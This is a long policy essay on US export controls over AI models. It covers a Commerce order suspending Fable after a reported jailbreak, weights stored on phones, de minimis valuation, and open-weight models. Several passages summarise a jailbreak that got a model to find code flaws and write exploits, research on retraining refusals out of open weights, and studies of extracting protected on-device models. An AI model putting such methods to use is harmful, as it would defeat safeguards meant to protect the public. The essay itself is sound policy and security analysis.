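BIS left one possibility open in 2014, when it added that "there may be export of technology in this context". It classed model weights as technology in 2025, so Commerce could argue that each answer releases some of the technology in the model. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* rejects this argument. In a 2016 rule, BIS explained that technology is released only when somebody actually reveals it, and that theoretical access is not enough. A Fable user sees no weights, design or source code.

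Commerce would likely reply that access allows distillation, which Anthropic itself has accused Chinese companies of doing to its models. The Harvard essay responds with an analogy to object code, which the deemed-export rule excludes even though an engineer can laboriously turn it back into source code. The analogy is weaker for users abroad, because sending them object code is an export. Commerce would still have to show that sending those users an answer amounts to sending them the model, which is hard to argue when the model has not moved.

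The models' answers are a better target for export controls. The EAR define technology as information needed to develop, produce or use an item, so an answer containing controlled know-how could be an export, just as a technical manual can be. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* describes the Law Reform Institute's tests of models from four leading American developers. In response to plain questions, each model produced information that probably counts as controlled weapons data in at least one category, though the testers did not build anything to check that the information was right. This theory supports controlling particular answers, but Lutnick restricted two whole models without naming any controlled item they would help someone make.

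Many in Congress apparently thought BIS lacked power over remote use. On January 12, 2026, the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS regulate foreigners' access to controlled items through a network, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins (2026). The bill was still in a Senate committee when Lutnick wrote to Anthropic. Five days after his letter, Representative Lawler (2026) offered the same text as an amendment to another bill. Legislators sometimes pass a law only to remove doubt, so the bill does not prove that BIS lacked the power. But BIS also avoided the question in its remote-access rule of November 2026. Morrison Foerster describes the rule as an end-use control on the chips in a data center, which are physical goods that somebody has to ship.

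The existing regulations gave only weak support for a ban on all foreign use. A judge might have said so or deferred to a claim of national security. Legion LegalTech, an American company that had built its platform on Fable and had employees in Canada, sued the government in Washington on June 23. It asked the court to cancel the order, arguing among other things that Commerce had exceeded its powers under the 2018 act. Legion dropped the suit once access returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, a page published by its law firm, Spencer Fane. Daniel Bernstein's challenge to the encryption rules also ended without a final ruling because the government changed its position first.

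### What the two sides said about the danger

The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. They had found a "jailbreak", a way of prompting Fable that got past its safeguards. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, called the result a working cyber weapon. According to Rozenshtein's summary of Sacks's account, officials asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused. Semafor also reported a worry that Anthropic had given Mythos to a partner with close links to China, reportedly a South Korean telecommunications company.

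Anthropic called the jailbreak narrow. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described the technique as essentially asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws, and objected to "recalling a commercial model deployed to hundreds of millions of people" on that basis. Anthropic later found that three less capable models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. Fable had also written code to exploit one of the flaws, as could every other model Anthropic tested.

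Anthropic ran these tests itself, but anyone with the Amazon report could repeat them. They show that this jailbreak gave attackers little they could not get elsewhere. They don't rule out that a better jailbreak would unlock the full abilities of Mythos, and Anthropic expects that someone will eventually find one that works broadly.

Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, answered questions about the order at a House budget hearing on July 14. A member asked about a report that Amazon's chief executive had raised the matter with the White House. "It wasn't based on a phone call," Kessler replied, according to S&P Global (2026), and he attributed the order to the government's evaluation of the risks. He added that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, another Commerce office, does such assessments. Anthropic reports that researchers from that office tested Fable's old and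 new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong. Strong safeguards can still have a flaw, but Commerce offered no test result showing how serious this one was.

Kessler also confirmed that "is informed" letters do not need approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review license applications. Members of both parties questioned governing by private letter. Kessler told them that developers now knew of the "tools at our disposal" for restricting a model. The government could use these tools against developers that ignore President Trump's executive order of June 2, which invites them to share new models with the government up to 30 days before release.

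The order pressured Anthropic into making changes. Within 18 days, the company had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. It blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless programming requests. Anthropic also promised government testers earlier access to future models.

### Why one letter was enough

Anthropic could comply on a Friday evening because no customer had a copy of either model. Customers used the models through Anthropic's services or the cloud platforms of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and servers computed every answer. Refusing requests therefore ended all use in every country. BIS needed no inspectors abroad, and restoring service later was almost as simple as stopping it.

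The shutdown also cut off every Fable user, including American hospitals and programmers, partly because companies had had little export-control reason to record customers' nationality since the 2009 opinion. The shutdown gave foreign buyers a reason to want a model they could run themselves. The day after the order, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2, which anyone may download and run. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI Industry?*, treat the release as a response to the order. Z.ai could not have trained the model in a day, but it did advertise access without borders.

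### The same letter and a hundred million phones

Suppose that Lutnick had sent the letter to an American phone maker instead. The company stores a proprietary model on every phone it sells, and 100 million of these phones are already in use, most of them abroad. The letter to Anthropic covered four kinds of act, which HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* (2026) lists: sending the model out of the United States, sending it from one foreign country to another, transferring it within a foreign country, and releasing it to a foreigner in the United States. On phones, those terms would work as follows:

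| Act | Would the letter stop it? |
|---|---|
| The company ships new phones with the model abroad | Yes, though it could remove the model and ship the phones |
| Foreign users download the model from the company's server | Yes |
| The company sends phones abroad an update containing a new copy of the model | Yes |
| An independent shop abroad sells phones from its stock | Doubtful, since BIS informed only the company |
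| An owner abroad gives someone a copy of the weights | Perhaps a violation, but BIS would rarely find out |
| An owner uses the model already on the phone | No, because nobody sends or transfers anything |

The last row matters most because a license requirement applies before an export, and these phones have already left the country. The model runs on the phone itself, so the company receives no requests that it could refuse. It could comply fully with the letter while all 100 million copies kept working. Some makers may be able to disable a stored model remotely, but Lutnick's terms for Anthropic concerned future exports and would not have required that.

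If the company sells 100 million phones a year, or about 274,000 a day, an 18-day order would hold back about 4.9 million. That is less than 5% of the copies already in use, and BIS could not track down those copies. According to Kessler (2026), in *FY27 BIS Budget*, its enforcement unit had 299 positions in fiscal 2026, or one for every 334,000 phones.

BIS has always treated sending software to a foreign customer as an export, so the phone maker's defenders could not argue, as Anthropic's did, that the company was only providing a service. The company might say that the model is harmless or widely available, but it could not deny shipping it. Commerce would therefore have clearer authority over the installed model, although it would get quicker results against the hosted one.

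Repairs would also be harder for the phone maker. Anthropic put its new classifier on its servers, so every Fable user got it at once. The phone maker would have to send its fix to each device, and if the fix included a retrained model, the letter would block it along with other updates. Foreign owners would keep the flawed version until BIS licensed or exempted the update. Even then, owners who preferred the old version could decline to install the new one.

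## Models shipped inside phones, browsers and personal computers

Google, Apple and Microsoft install AI models on their customers' devices, including many outside the United States. No entry on the US control list specifically covers the weights of those models, so the deleted entry, ECCN 4E091, is the best guide to how a control on them might work. Under that entry, a low-cost model on a phone would have stayed controlled even though the phone was not. The companies encrypt some of the model files and can replace them remotely, but neither measure reliably stops a device's owner from copying them.

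### What ships today

Google's on-device model for Android phones is Gemini Nano. The first generation, from December 2023, came in versions with 1.8 billion and 3.25 billion weights, stored at 4 bits each. Google distilled both from larger Gemini models. According to Google's *Announcing Gemma 4 in the AICore Developer Preview*, the next generation, Gemini Nano 4, builds on Gemma 4, whose weights anyone may download. Gemini Nano 4 comes in two sizes, E2B and E4B, which behave roughly like models with 2 billion and 4 billion weights. Google planned to have it on phones in late 2026. Chrome on desktop computers can also download a Gemini Nano model.

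In June 2026 Apple introduced two on-device models. AFM 3 Core has 3 billion weights, and AFM 3 Core Advanced, for Apple's most capable devices, has 20 billion. A model that large would normally be too big for a phone, because all of its weights would have to fit in working memory. Apple instead keeps the full model in flash storage, where photos and apps are also stored, and loads only 1 to 4 billion weights for each request, so memory no longer strictly limits the size of a phone's model.

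Microsoft has used Phi Silica on its Copilot+ laptops since 2024. *Microsoft Aion Instruct* (Al-Joundi, 2026) announced that a smaller model, Aion Instruct, would replace it on ordinary customers' machines in late January 2027. Aion Instruct can read about 32,000 tokens at a time, compared with 3,500 for Phi Silica. *Microsoft Ships Aion Instruct, a 2.3B Open Model* (Faisal, 2026) reports that it is already the built-in model of Microsoft's Edge browser. A larger model, Aion 1.0 Plan, can use software tools and manage files, and Microsoft's *Build 2026* (2026) describes it as part of Windows on capable computers.

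| Model | Weights | File at 4 bits per weight | Can anyone download the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Nano 4 | About 2 or 4 billion | 1 or 2 GB | The model it builds on, yes |
| AFM 3 Core | 3 billion | 1.5 GB | No |
| AFM 3 Core Advanced | 20 billion | 10 GB | No |
| Phi Silica | 3.8 billion | 1.9 GB | The model it builds on, yes |
| Aion Instruct | 2.3 billion | 1.2 GB | Yes |
| Aion 1.0 Plan | 14 billion | 7 GB | Not announced |

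The file sizes are calculated, and real files differ because makers mix precisions. Apple, for example, uses palettization, which replaces each weight with a short reference to a table of shared values, according to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026).

Apple sells well over 200 million iPhones a year, and every iPhone it has introduced since September 2024 can run its on-device AI. iPhones alone probably account for hundreds of millions of capable devices, although not every owner has the AI model installed.

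### How able these models are

Makers mostly compare their on-device models with other small ones. Apple's human graders preferred AFM 3 Core to its 2025 predecessor on 45.6% of text prompts and the predecessor on 23.3%. This measures progress within one product line, not the gap between the on-device model and the best hosted models. Apple's practice of sending complex reasoning and multi-step tasks to its largest server model is more informative about that gap.

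In 2024 Phi-3.5-mini, the open model from which Microsoft derived Phi Silica, scored about 69% on a broad exam of general knowledge, while the best hosted models scored about 88%. Cutting Phi Silica's weights to 4 bits lowered its scores a little further, according to Microsoft's *Phi Silica, small but mighty on-device SLM* (2024). Its score on a test of everyday physical reasoning fell from 80.5% to 79.8%, and its score on college computer science fell from 57% to 48%. The computer science exam has only 100 questions, so the second drop may be partly chance, but scores fell on all twelve tests.

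Newer models have similar weaknesses. Android Authority tried pre-release versions of Gemini Nano 4 alongside another on-device model, and all three failed to count the letter "r" in "strawberry". Faisal reports that Microsoft's documentation for Aion Instruct warns of factual errors and difficulty with complex reasoning. These models are built to summarize, rewrite and translate, and the dangers BIS cited for 4E091, such as help with biological weapons, would require far more capable models. The case for controlling on-device weights therefore concerns future models more than those in the table.

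### Different models in China

Device makers already vary their on-device AI by country, and China is the clearest case. In February 2025 Alibaba's chairman, Joe Tsai, said that Apple had chosen Alibaba to supply AI for iPhones sold there. Samsung turned to Baidu in 2024 for some AI features of its Chinese Galaxy phones, though many of those features run on servers. Phones sold in mainland China generally lack Google's services. Microsoft's developer documentation listed Phi Silica as unavailable in China in 2025.

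Chinese law explains much of this, and American export controls had little to do with it. Since August 2023, companies have had to register generative AI services with regulators before offering them to the Chinese public, and in practice the process has favored domestic models.

A company that already builds a separate Chinese version could comply fairly cheaply with a future control on weights that covered only China, whereas the worldwide license requirement in 4E091 would have affected every market. But a China-only rule would deny Chinese customers little, because Chinese companies make their own models. The phone maker Vivo, for example, announced an on-device model with 3 billion weights in 2024.

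### Does selling the device publish the weights?

Shipping a model inside a device does not publish its weights if the maker locks them and forbids copying, because the exclusion for published material in the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) requires that people be free to pass the material on. Microsoft, by contrast, has posted the weights of Aion Instruct on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, under the MIT license, which lets anyone copy and resell them. Those weights are published and therefore outside the EAR, even when a manufacturer puts them in a laptop, though the laptop itself remains subject to the ordinary rules.

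A leaked model is harder to classify. If somebody copied a controlled model off a phone and posted it on a public website, the upload would be an illegal export. But the definition of "published" does not specify who must make the file available, or whether that person needs the owner's permission. Under a literal reading, a thief could take the weights outside the EAR by posting them. BIS could answer that the owner's copyright still restricts copying, so the file is not free of restrictions. The wording supports either reading, and once the file was public, the dispute would matter mainly for punishing people who passed it on.

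The Bureau of Industry and Security exempts some encrypted files from export controls, but not those intentionally stored in an arms-embargoed country. A maker that sells phones in China or Russia therefore cannot claim that it exports nothing because the weights leave the country encrypted.

BIS counts any shipment out of the United States as an export, whether or not anyone looks inside. The maker of a phone sold in Brazil therefore could not rely solely on the argument that a "release" of technology happens only when a foreigner sees it, and that the phone's owner never sees the weights. The maker would need the encryption exemption, but it would be shipping the encrypted file together with a device that decrypts it. BIS separately requires authorization to hand over a key when the sender knows that doing so will result in an unauthorized release. The exemption fits a company storing its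 own files on a foreign server much better than a product that decrypts its contents for every customer.

### Software or technology?

Model weights do not fit neatly into the EAR's categories of software and technology. The EAR define software as programs, meaning sequences of instructions for a computer, and technology as information needed to develop, produce or use something. A file of weights contains no instructions, only numbers that a separate program reads and uses in its calculations. An engineer also could not learn how to build something from those numbers, as they could from a blueprint.

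In 2025, BIS settled by rule whether model weights are software or technology when it put them in a technology entry, 4E091. It had a strong reason to choose one category or the other, because information outside the definition of technology is not subject to the EAR. If a court decided that weights were neither software nor technology, BIS would have no authority over them under its present rules. 4E091 is now gone, and no current entry puts weights in either category.

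The choice matters to makers because technology cannot receive the lighter treatment that mass-market encryption software gets.

### Which of these models would 4E091 have covered?

Three of the six models in the table, Gemini Nano 4, Phi Silica and Aion Instruct, would probably have fallen outside the entry because their weights, or the weights they build on, are public. The entry excluded published models and allowed a generous amount of further training on them.

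Apple's models are closed, but they are small. If Apple trained its 20-billion-weight model on 15 trillion tokens and every weight took part in every calculation, the total would be:

**6 × 20 billion × 15 trillion = 1.8 × 10²⁴ operations**

That is under 2% of the 10²⁶ threshold, and the true figure would be lower because only some of the weights are active at a time.

Distillation could change whether a small model is controlled. *Large-Model AI for Apple Devices* reports that Apple distilled its 2026 models from unidentified Gemini models. Under the counting rule in 4E091, if a closed Gemini model's unpublished output had accounted for more than 10% of an Apple model's training, Apple would have had to add all of the Gemini model's training operations to its own total. If the Gemini model had been trained above the threshold, even the 3-billion-weight iPhone model would then have fallen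 under the entry, unless the exclusion for models weaker than the best open one applied.

Apple describes the models as custom-built with Google and lists synthetic data (data generated by other models or programs) among its training sources, but does not say what share of the training data is synthetic. An outsider therefore cannot tell whether one of the world's most widely sold products would have needed a license for every country, and BIS would have had to ask Apple to find out.

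### Forty dollars of weights

If a Korean company installs an American model worth $40 per copy on an $800 phone, the weights make up 5% of the phone's value. That is below both de minimis limits, which are 10% for embargoed countries and 25% for the rest. In a $100 smart speaker, the same file makes up 40% of the value, which is above both limits. On the percentages alone, only the phone would be exempt.

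But the percentages rarely matter, because the de minimis rule does not cover technology inside goods and covers bundled software only if it is subject to the lightest controls. The result depends on how BIS classifies the weights. The table shows this for a phone and a speaker with no other controlled American parts.

| How BIS controls the weights | Destination | $800 phone | $100 speaker |
|---|---|---|---|
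| Technology under 4E091 | Any country | Weights stay controlled | Weights stay controlled |
| Software with a national security control | Any country that needs a license | Weights stay controlled | Weights stay controlled |
| Software with anti-terrorism controls only | Brazil | Exempt, since the weights don't count | Exempt, since the weights don't count |
| Software with anti-terrorism controls only | Iran | Exempt at 5% | Subject to the EAR at 40% |

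The percentage makes a difference only in the last row. Software with anti-terrorism controls needs no license for Brazil, so it does not count as controlled content there. It counts for Iran, and the cheap speaker exceeds the limit. In the first two rows, BIS would judge the weights by themselves, and the Korean company would need a license to send them to Brazil on either product. It could instead delete the model before shipping the phone.

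The company might also blend the American weights into a larger model of its own, since BIS does apply the thresholds to foreign technology mixed with American technology. With $40 of American content, the combined model would have to be worth at least $160 per copy to stay within 25%. The company would also have to file the one-time report that BIS requires for technology. While 4E091 was in force, the foreign direct product rule for weights was a further obstacle, because it covered models that companies modified abroad if they had produced them on controlled American chips.

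The device's price doesn't count for later copies of a model either, because BIS treats them as separate exports. This would apply to many of these models, since Edge downloads its model only when a website or feature first needs it, and Android and Windows replace their models in the background.

### Pricing something nobody sells

The $40 figure was an assumption, and a real price would be hard to find because nobody buys Gemini Nano or AFM 3 Core separately. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidelines for De Minimis Rules* require a fair market price. Where no independent sale exists, they allow another reliable method, such as comparable prices or production and distribution costs. The method must match the company's normal business practice, and the company may not reduce the value through depreciation.

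Each method gives a different answer. Suppose a model cost $10 million to develop, a comparable hosted model costs $0.40 per million tokens, and a typical customer uses a million tokens a month for three years.

| Method | Value per copy | Share of $800 phone | Share of $100 speaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development cost spread over 100 million devices | $0.10 | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| Development cost spread over 250,000 devices | $40 | 5% | 40% |
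| Price of the same use on a hosted model | $14.40 | 1.8% | 14.4% |
| Price of a similar open-weight model | $0 | 0% | 0% |

Every method gives a share below 10% on the expensive phone, but whether the same file passes on the cheap speaker depends on the method. The cost method also has a perverse result, because selling more copies lowers the value of each one and makes it easier for the company to stay under the limit.

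Actual license fees would be better evidence of what a model is worth. Bloomberg reported in November 2025 that Apple was preparing to pay Google about $1 billion a year for AI technology. Across roughly 230 million iPhones a year, that is a little over $4 per phone, or about half a percent of an $800 price. Most of that is presumably for models on servers, so the weights on the phone would be worth less.

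A company under pressure could choose whichever defensible valuation method gives the lowest figure. Teledyne FLIR went further and negotiated an extra fee, partly to push its Chinese partner's camera below the 25% limit. A company that ships model weights in its devices might not need to invent a fee, because several honest methods already give the weights a low value.

### What the locks do against the owner

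Makers protect a stored model in several ways, and most of them work better against strangers than against the person holding the phone.

Encrypting the file stops anyone who copies the storage without the key from reading the weights. But the phone has to decrypt them to use them, so the owner has both the encrypted file and a device that opens it. Film studios faced this problem with DVDs, since every player needed a key. In 1999 programmers published software that decrypted the discs, and the studios could not change the players already in people's homes.

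Tying the decryption key to one device makes a copied model file useless on another. Apple has offered app developers a version of this since 2020. The phone fetches a model's key from Apple's servers when an app first loads the model, and it decrypts the weights only in memory. This stops people from extracting the model from a downloaded app, but it is weaker against an owner who controls the device running the model.

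Secure hardware is an isolated part of a processor that even the operating system cannot read. It protects small secrets such as keys and fingerprint data well, but phones generally run large models on their main AI processors, which are much faster and have far more memory. Researchers have tried keeping only the most sensitive layers of a model in the secure area. In *No Privacy Left Outside* (2024), Ziqi Zhang and colleagues tested existing schemes of this kind and found that attackers could still learn a good deal about the protected layers.

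Android also keeps apps from accessing the model directly. According to Luciq, a company that makes tools for app developers, apps send requests to a system service called AICore and get text back, without carrying the weights themselves. A malicious app therefore cannot simply read the model. Luciq also notes that Gemini Nano does not work on rooted phones, whose owners have taken full control of the operating system. Neither measure affects weights that have already been copied off a device.

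All these protections make it harder to obtain the first unlocked copy of a model, but not later copies, since anyone with the unlocked file can share it.

### How often people have recovered shipped models

Studies of phone apps suggest that for years developers did little to protect the models inside them. *A First Look at Deep Learning Apps on Smartphones* (Mengwei Xu and colleagues, 2019) examined 16,500 popular Android apps and found 211 that used deep learning. Developers had disguised only about 39% of the models and encrypted about 19%.

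Two years later, in *Mind Your Weight(s)*, Zhichuang Sun and colleagues analyzed 46,753 apps from American and Chinese stores and found 1,468 with on-device models. Of these, 41% did not protect their models. The researchers recovered models from 66% of the protected apps they tried. If that rate held for every protected app, about 80% of the apps with models were exposed.

*DeMistify* (2024), the most recent of these studies, found much the same. Pengcheng Ren and colleagues tried to take and reuse the models in 1,511 leading apps and succeeded with 1,250 (83%). The three studies used different methods and samples, so the figures don't show a trend. The models were mostly small ones for tasks such as recognizing faces or bank cards, and app developers had to protect them on somebody else's operating system. Google, Apple and Microsoft control the whole system, so they should be able to protect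 theirs better.

Their record is still imperfect. In mid-2024 users posted files on Hugging Face that they identified as the weights of Gemini Nano, taken from a test version of Chrome. In 2025 a developer published decrypted copies of the files that Apple uses to filter its on-device model's answers. These files did not contain the model's weights, but Apple had encrypted them and shipped them with the same system.

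These cases involved hobbyists with little to gain, because open-weight models of similar size were already free. A government would have a much stronger reason to recover a controlled model that had no free equivalent, and it could buy as many phones as it needed. The risk to a model worth controlling is therefore probably higher than these cases suggest.

### Switching off a model that has already shipped

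Makers can remove or replace a model on devices they have already sold. Microsoft will do this on many laptops when it replaces Phi Silica with Aion Instruct, and most app developers will not have to change anything. Windows Update downloads and installs new versions of Phi Silica automatically. According to Google's *About Android AICore*, an Android phone keeps the old and new versions of a model for up to three days in case the new one fails, then deletes the old one. A maker could use the same update channel to send an instruction to delete a model, and a control on weights would not block that instruction because it would contain no weights.

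Companies have remotely deleted content and software from customers' devices before. In July 2009 Amazon deleted copies of George Orwell's *1984* from customers' Kindle readers because the seller had no right to the book, and it apologized after an outcry. In March 2011 Google removed malicious apps from Android phones.

Samsung's 2016 recall of the Galaxy Note 7 is the best guide to how complete such an effort can be. The phone's battery could catch fire, airlines banned the phone, and Samsung offered refunds. Even so, about 7% of the roughly 1.9 million phones in the United States had not been returned by that December. Samsung then released an update that stopped them from charging, though Verizon at first refused to distribute it. If 7% of 100 million phones escaped a similar campaign, 7 million copies of a model would remain, and without a fire risk, owners would have less reason to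 cooperate.

BIS could more effectively control models already installed abroad if makers designed them to expire. Under a provision BIS added in December 2024, a software license key needs the same authorization as the software it unlocks. If BIS imposes a new license requirement after the sale, later keys need a license too, including keys that renew an existing right to use the software. If a phone's model needed a new key every 90 days, a new control could stop installed copies abroad from working within three months. The provision covers only software and hardware, so if BIS again classed model weights as technology, it would have to rely on its separate rule about releasing access information, which depends on what the sender knows.

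An expiring key would take away one of the makers' main selling points, offline use. Google advertises that Gemini Nano works without a network connection, and a model that needed regular renewal would be unreliable for travelers and people with poor connections. The key also wouldn't stop copies that somebody had already unlocked, because those would run without it.

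## Open-weight models that run on consumer hardware

Anyone who wants a capable model on their own computer can download one that its developer has published, without having to break the protections on Apple's or Google's models. Published weights fall outside the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), and the 2025 control on weights also exempted them. Requiring a license for the models that manufacturers install therefore achieves little once a free model of similar ability runs on the same machine. In 2025, it took six to twelve months for such a model to become available for a computer with one top gaming card. Open models that need far more memory now trail the best hosted ones by about three months.

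### One graphics card against the frontier

In August 2025 Epoch AI measured how long it took for open models that run on a single Nvidia gaming card to match the best models in the world. It first worked out the largest model that fits in the card's memory, about 28 billion weights for the RTX 4090 and 40 billion for the RTX 5090. It then collected the scores of the best open models under that limit and of the best models of any kind, and drew a line through each group's record scores over time. The delay is the average time between the two lines.

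| Test | What it measures | Average delay |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 7.4 months |
| MMLU-Pro | Hard questions in many subjects | 7.3 months |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | Combined score from several tests | 6.3 months |
| LM Arena | Which of two answers people prefer | 12.4 months |

OpenAI's o1 answered 75% of the GPQA-Diamond questions correctly in December 2024. In July 2025, LG released EXAONE 4.0, a model with 32 billion weights, which answered 74% correctly. It was small enough to run on an RTX 5090, a graphics card that cost under $2,500.

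The first three figures overlap because the combined index includes the other two tests. Epoch also warned that developers are more likely to tune small open models for particular tests, so the delay in everyday use may be longer. The calculation assumed short conversations of about 8,000 tokens. Models that reason at length can write 20,000 tokens per answer, and the extra working memory needed would reduce the largest model an RTX 5090 can run from 40 billion weights to about 25 billion.

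The August 2025 measurement is still the newest one for consumer cards in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, which lists its work through October 2026. Epoch's later studies compare open models of any size. If the delay has not changed, a gaming card now runs the equivalent of the best hosted models from between December 2025 and early June 2026. The later end of that range is doubtful because Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, and the best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, did not match it until December. Ergo has 1.1 trillion weights, too many for a gaming card.

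Expensive laptops can hold larger models than gaming cards, but they run them more slowly. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026) tracked the best open model that would run on a MacBook Pro with 128 gigabytes of memory. The best model's score on the Artificial Analysis index rose from 10 in May 2024 to 47 in May 2026, while the laptop's maximum memory stayed the same. The improvement came almost entirely from better models and stronger compression. The article describes it as intelligence doubling every 10.7 months, which reads too much into an average of test scores.

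### Larger open models

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, AI researcher Raschka (2026) measured how far open models of any size lag behind closed ones. For each open model, Raschka found the first day on which a publicly available closed model had reached the same score and counted the days since. On December 3, 2026, the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind, and Ergo was 177 days behind. These delays grow daily until someone releases a better open model. Kimi was 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights on November 4.

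The delay is longer for hacking. In October, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimated it at six to seven months, based on GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai. In July, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) had measured four to seven months for the previous version, GLM-5.2, compared with six to ten months in its earlier tests. Testers at the US Commerce Department's CAISI found GLM-5.2 about as good at hacking as Claude Opus 4.6, which had come out four months before GLM-5.2.

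Models six months behind the frontier are still capable enough to be dangerous. In a test Epoch published in late October, GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users had received the fixes, for about $1,000 per attack.

### What fits in memory

A model's file size is simple to calculate:

**Size in bytes = number of weights × bits per weight ÷ 8**

| Model | Weights | At 16 bits | At 4 bits |
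|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B (Google) | 31 billion | 62 GB | 15.5 GB |
| Ergo (Amazon) | 1.1 trillion | 2,200 GB | 550 GB |

For actual 4-bit files, Epoch uses 0.54 bytes per weight, which gives 16.7 gigabytes for the Gemma model. Epoch adds about 9 gigabytes for the conversation and other overhead, and the total of about 26 gigabytes fits on an RTX 5090, which has 32 gigabytes of memory, or on a well-equipped laptop. At 16 bits, the same model would need two RTX 5090s for the weights alone.

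By Epoch's figure, Ergo at 4 bits would need about 594 gigabytes of memory, or around twenty RTX 5090s. The cards would cost up to $50,000. Almost no household would spend that much, but a small company or a criminal group could afford it. The cards' combined speed would be about 1% of the 12,000,000 TPP at which the November 2026 rule on data centers applies. Someone in China who could not import RTX 5090s could use about forty RTX 5080s, which the AI-chip controls don't cover, although linking that many gaming cards is slow and awkward.

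Ergo uses only about 55 billion of its weights for each token, so an owner could in principle keep the rest on a disk, as Apple does with its largest iPhone model. But the active weights take up 27.5 gigabytes, and a fast consumer drive reads about 7 gigabytes per second. If every token needed a different set, the model would produce about one token every four seconds, though an owner could still run it overnight.

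Some leading open models are larger than Ergo. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, according to the investor Tunguz, and would take up 1,400 gigabytes at 4 bits per weight.

### Safeguards that the owner can remove

Anthropic could add a new filter for Fable on its own servers, but the developer of an open model cannot filter what people do with their copies. Developers usually train the model to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone with a copy can train the refusals away. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) cites research from May 2026 that found this retraining quick and easy. *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) describes a test by the nonprofit CivAI in which a Chinese open model without its safeguards answered a request for help making poliovirus.

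A stronger approach is to leave dangerous material out of the training data, so that users can extract less of it from the model. This will probably work less well for hacking, which draws heavily on ordinary programming skill. Suppose a company's old model passes 30% of the tasks on a hacking test. Its new model, trained without material about cyberattacks, passes 80%, compared with the 90% it would pass if trained on everything.

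In this hypothetical case, the filter doubles the new model's failure rate from 10% to 20% of tasks. But the company gives up only 10 of the 60 points that the new model would have gained over the old one. The other 50 come from general improvements in programming and reasoning, which a company cannot filter out and still sell a useful coding assistant.

Filtering suits biology better, because much of the danger there comes from specific knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien and colleagues trained models without text related to biological weapons. The models had 6.9 billion weights, a size that fits on a laptop, and did as well as unfiltered ones on unrelated tasks. They still resisted learning the removed kind of text when the researchers trained them further on up to 300 million tokens of it. Safeguards that developers add after training had usually failed within a few dozen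 steps of such further training.

Other results from filtering training data vary in strength. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (2025), researchers at Anthropic cut a model's above-chance accuracy on questions about dangerous weapons by a third without hurting its other scores. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), Neil Rathi and Alec Radford filtered out medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Their largest filtered model was about as good at medicine as an unfiltered model trained with a seven-thousandth of the computing power. Filtering worked better on larger models.

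Removing knowledge after training is much less reliable. Bruce Lee and colleagues found in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) that a few steps of further training brought the removed abilities back. The abilities were much harder to restore in a new model trained on the treated model's outputs. Google and Apple already distill their on-device models from larger ones, so they could use this method at little extra cost.

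The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* could still use dangerous information when someone supplied it, for example through a search tool, whereas the owner of a thermal camera cannot download missing detectors. Filtering therefore helps most against people who lack the information, and less against an expert who has the documents.

A developer can also test the worst case before it publishes a model's weights. OpenAI did this in August 2025 with gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models in years. It trained the larger model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, and the model still fell short of o3, a hosted model that OpenAI was already selling. That gave the company a reasonable basis for publishing, at least while o3 was near the frontier.

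### Washington and Beijing since July 2026

The American debate became heated over Kimi K3, which Moonshot announced on July 16. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of covertly distilling American models on a large scale. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions and Entity List designations would be "on the table". Moonshot published the weights anyway on July 27. Lawfare reported that the administration was also considering an executive order to make American companies liable for hosting Chinese models. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organizations signed a letter against broad restrictions.

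Uren and Dean Ball, an OpenAI executive, both doubted that distillation explained Kimi's quality, even though OpenAI had reason to blame it. If they are right, stopping distillation would not bring Moonshot's models down to the level of weaker ones for long.

The administration then moved toward a lighter approach. MacCarthy says its voluntary safety review for new models apparently leaves out open-weight ones, and attributes this partly to lobbying by Nvidia and a new group of smaller technology companies. In September Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reported that Washington had "debated a ban and declined it". Mozilla campaigns for open software, but Amazon's release of Ergo's weights on December 1 supports its account.

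Policy writers have mostly looked for a middle course. Remler (2026), in *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, argues against both banning Chinese models and ignoring their risks. MacCarthy (2026), in *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models*, would put them through the same mandatory safety tests as any other model.

China's government has also sent mixed signals. In a July speech, President Xi Jinping called for both encouraging open source and ensuring "security and controllability". Uren cited reports that Beijing was considering export restrictions on Chinese AI, including open weights, and predicted that the flow of capable open models would soon end. It had not ended by early December, as the release of Kimi K3.1 Pro showed.

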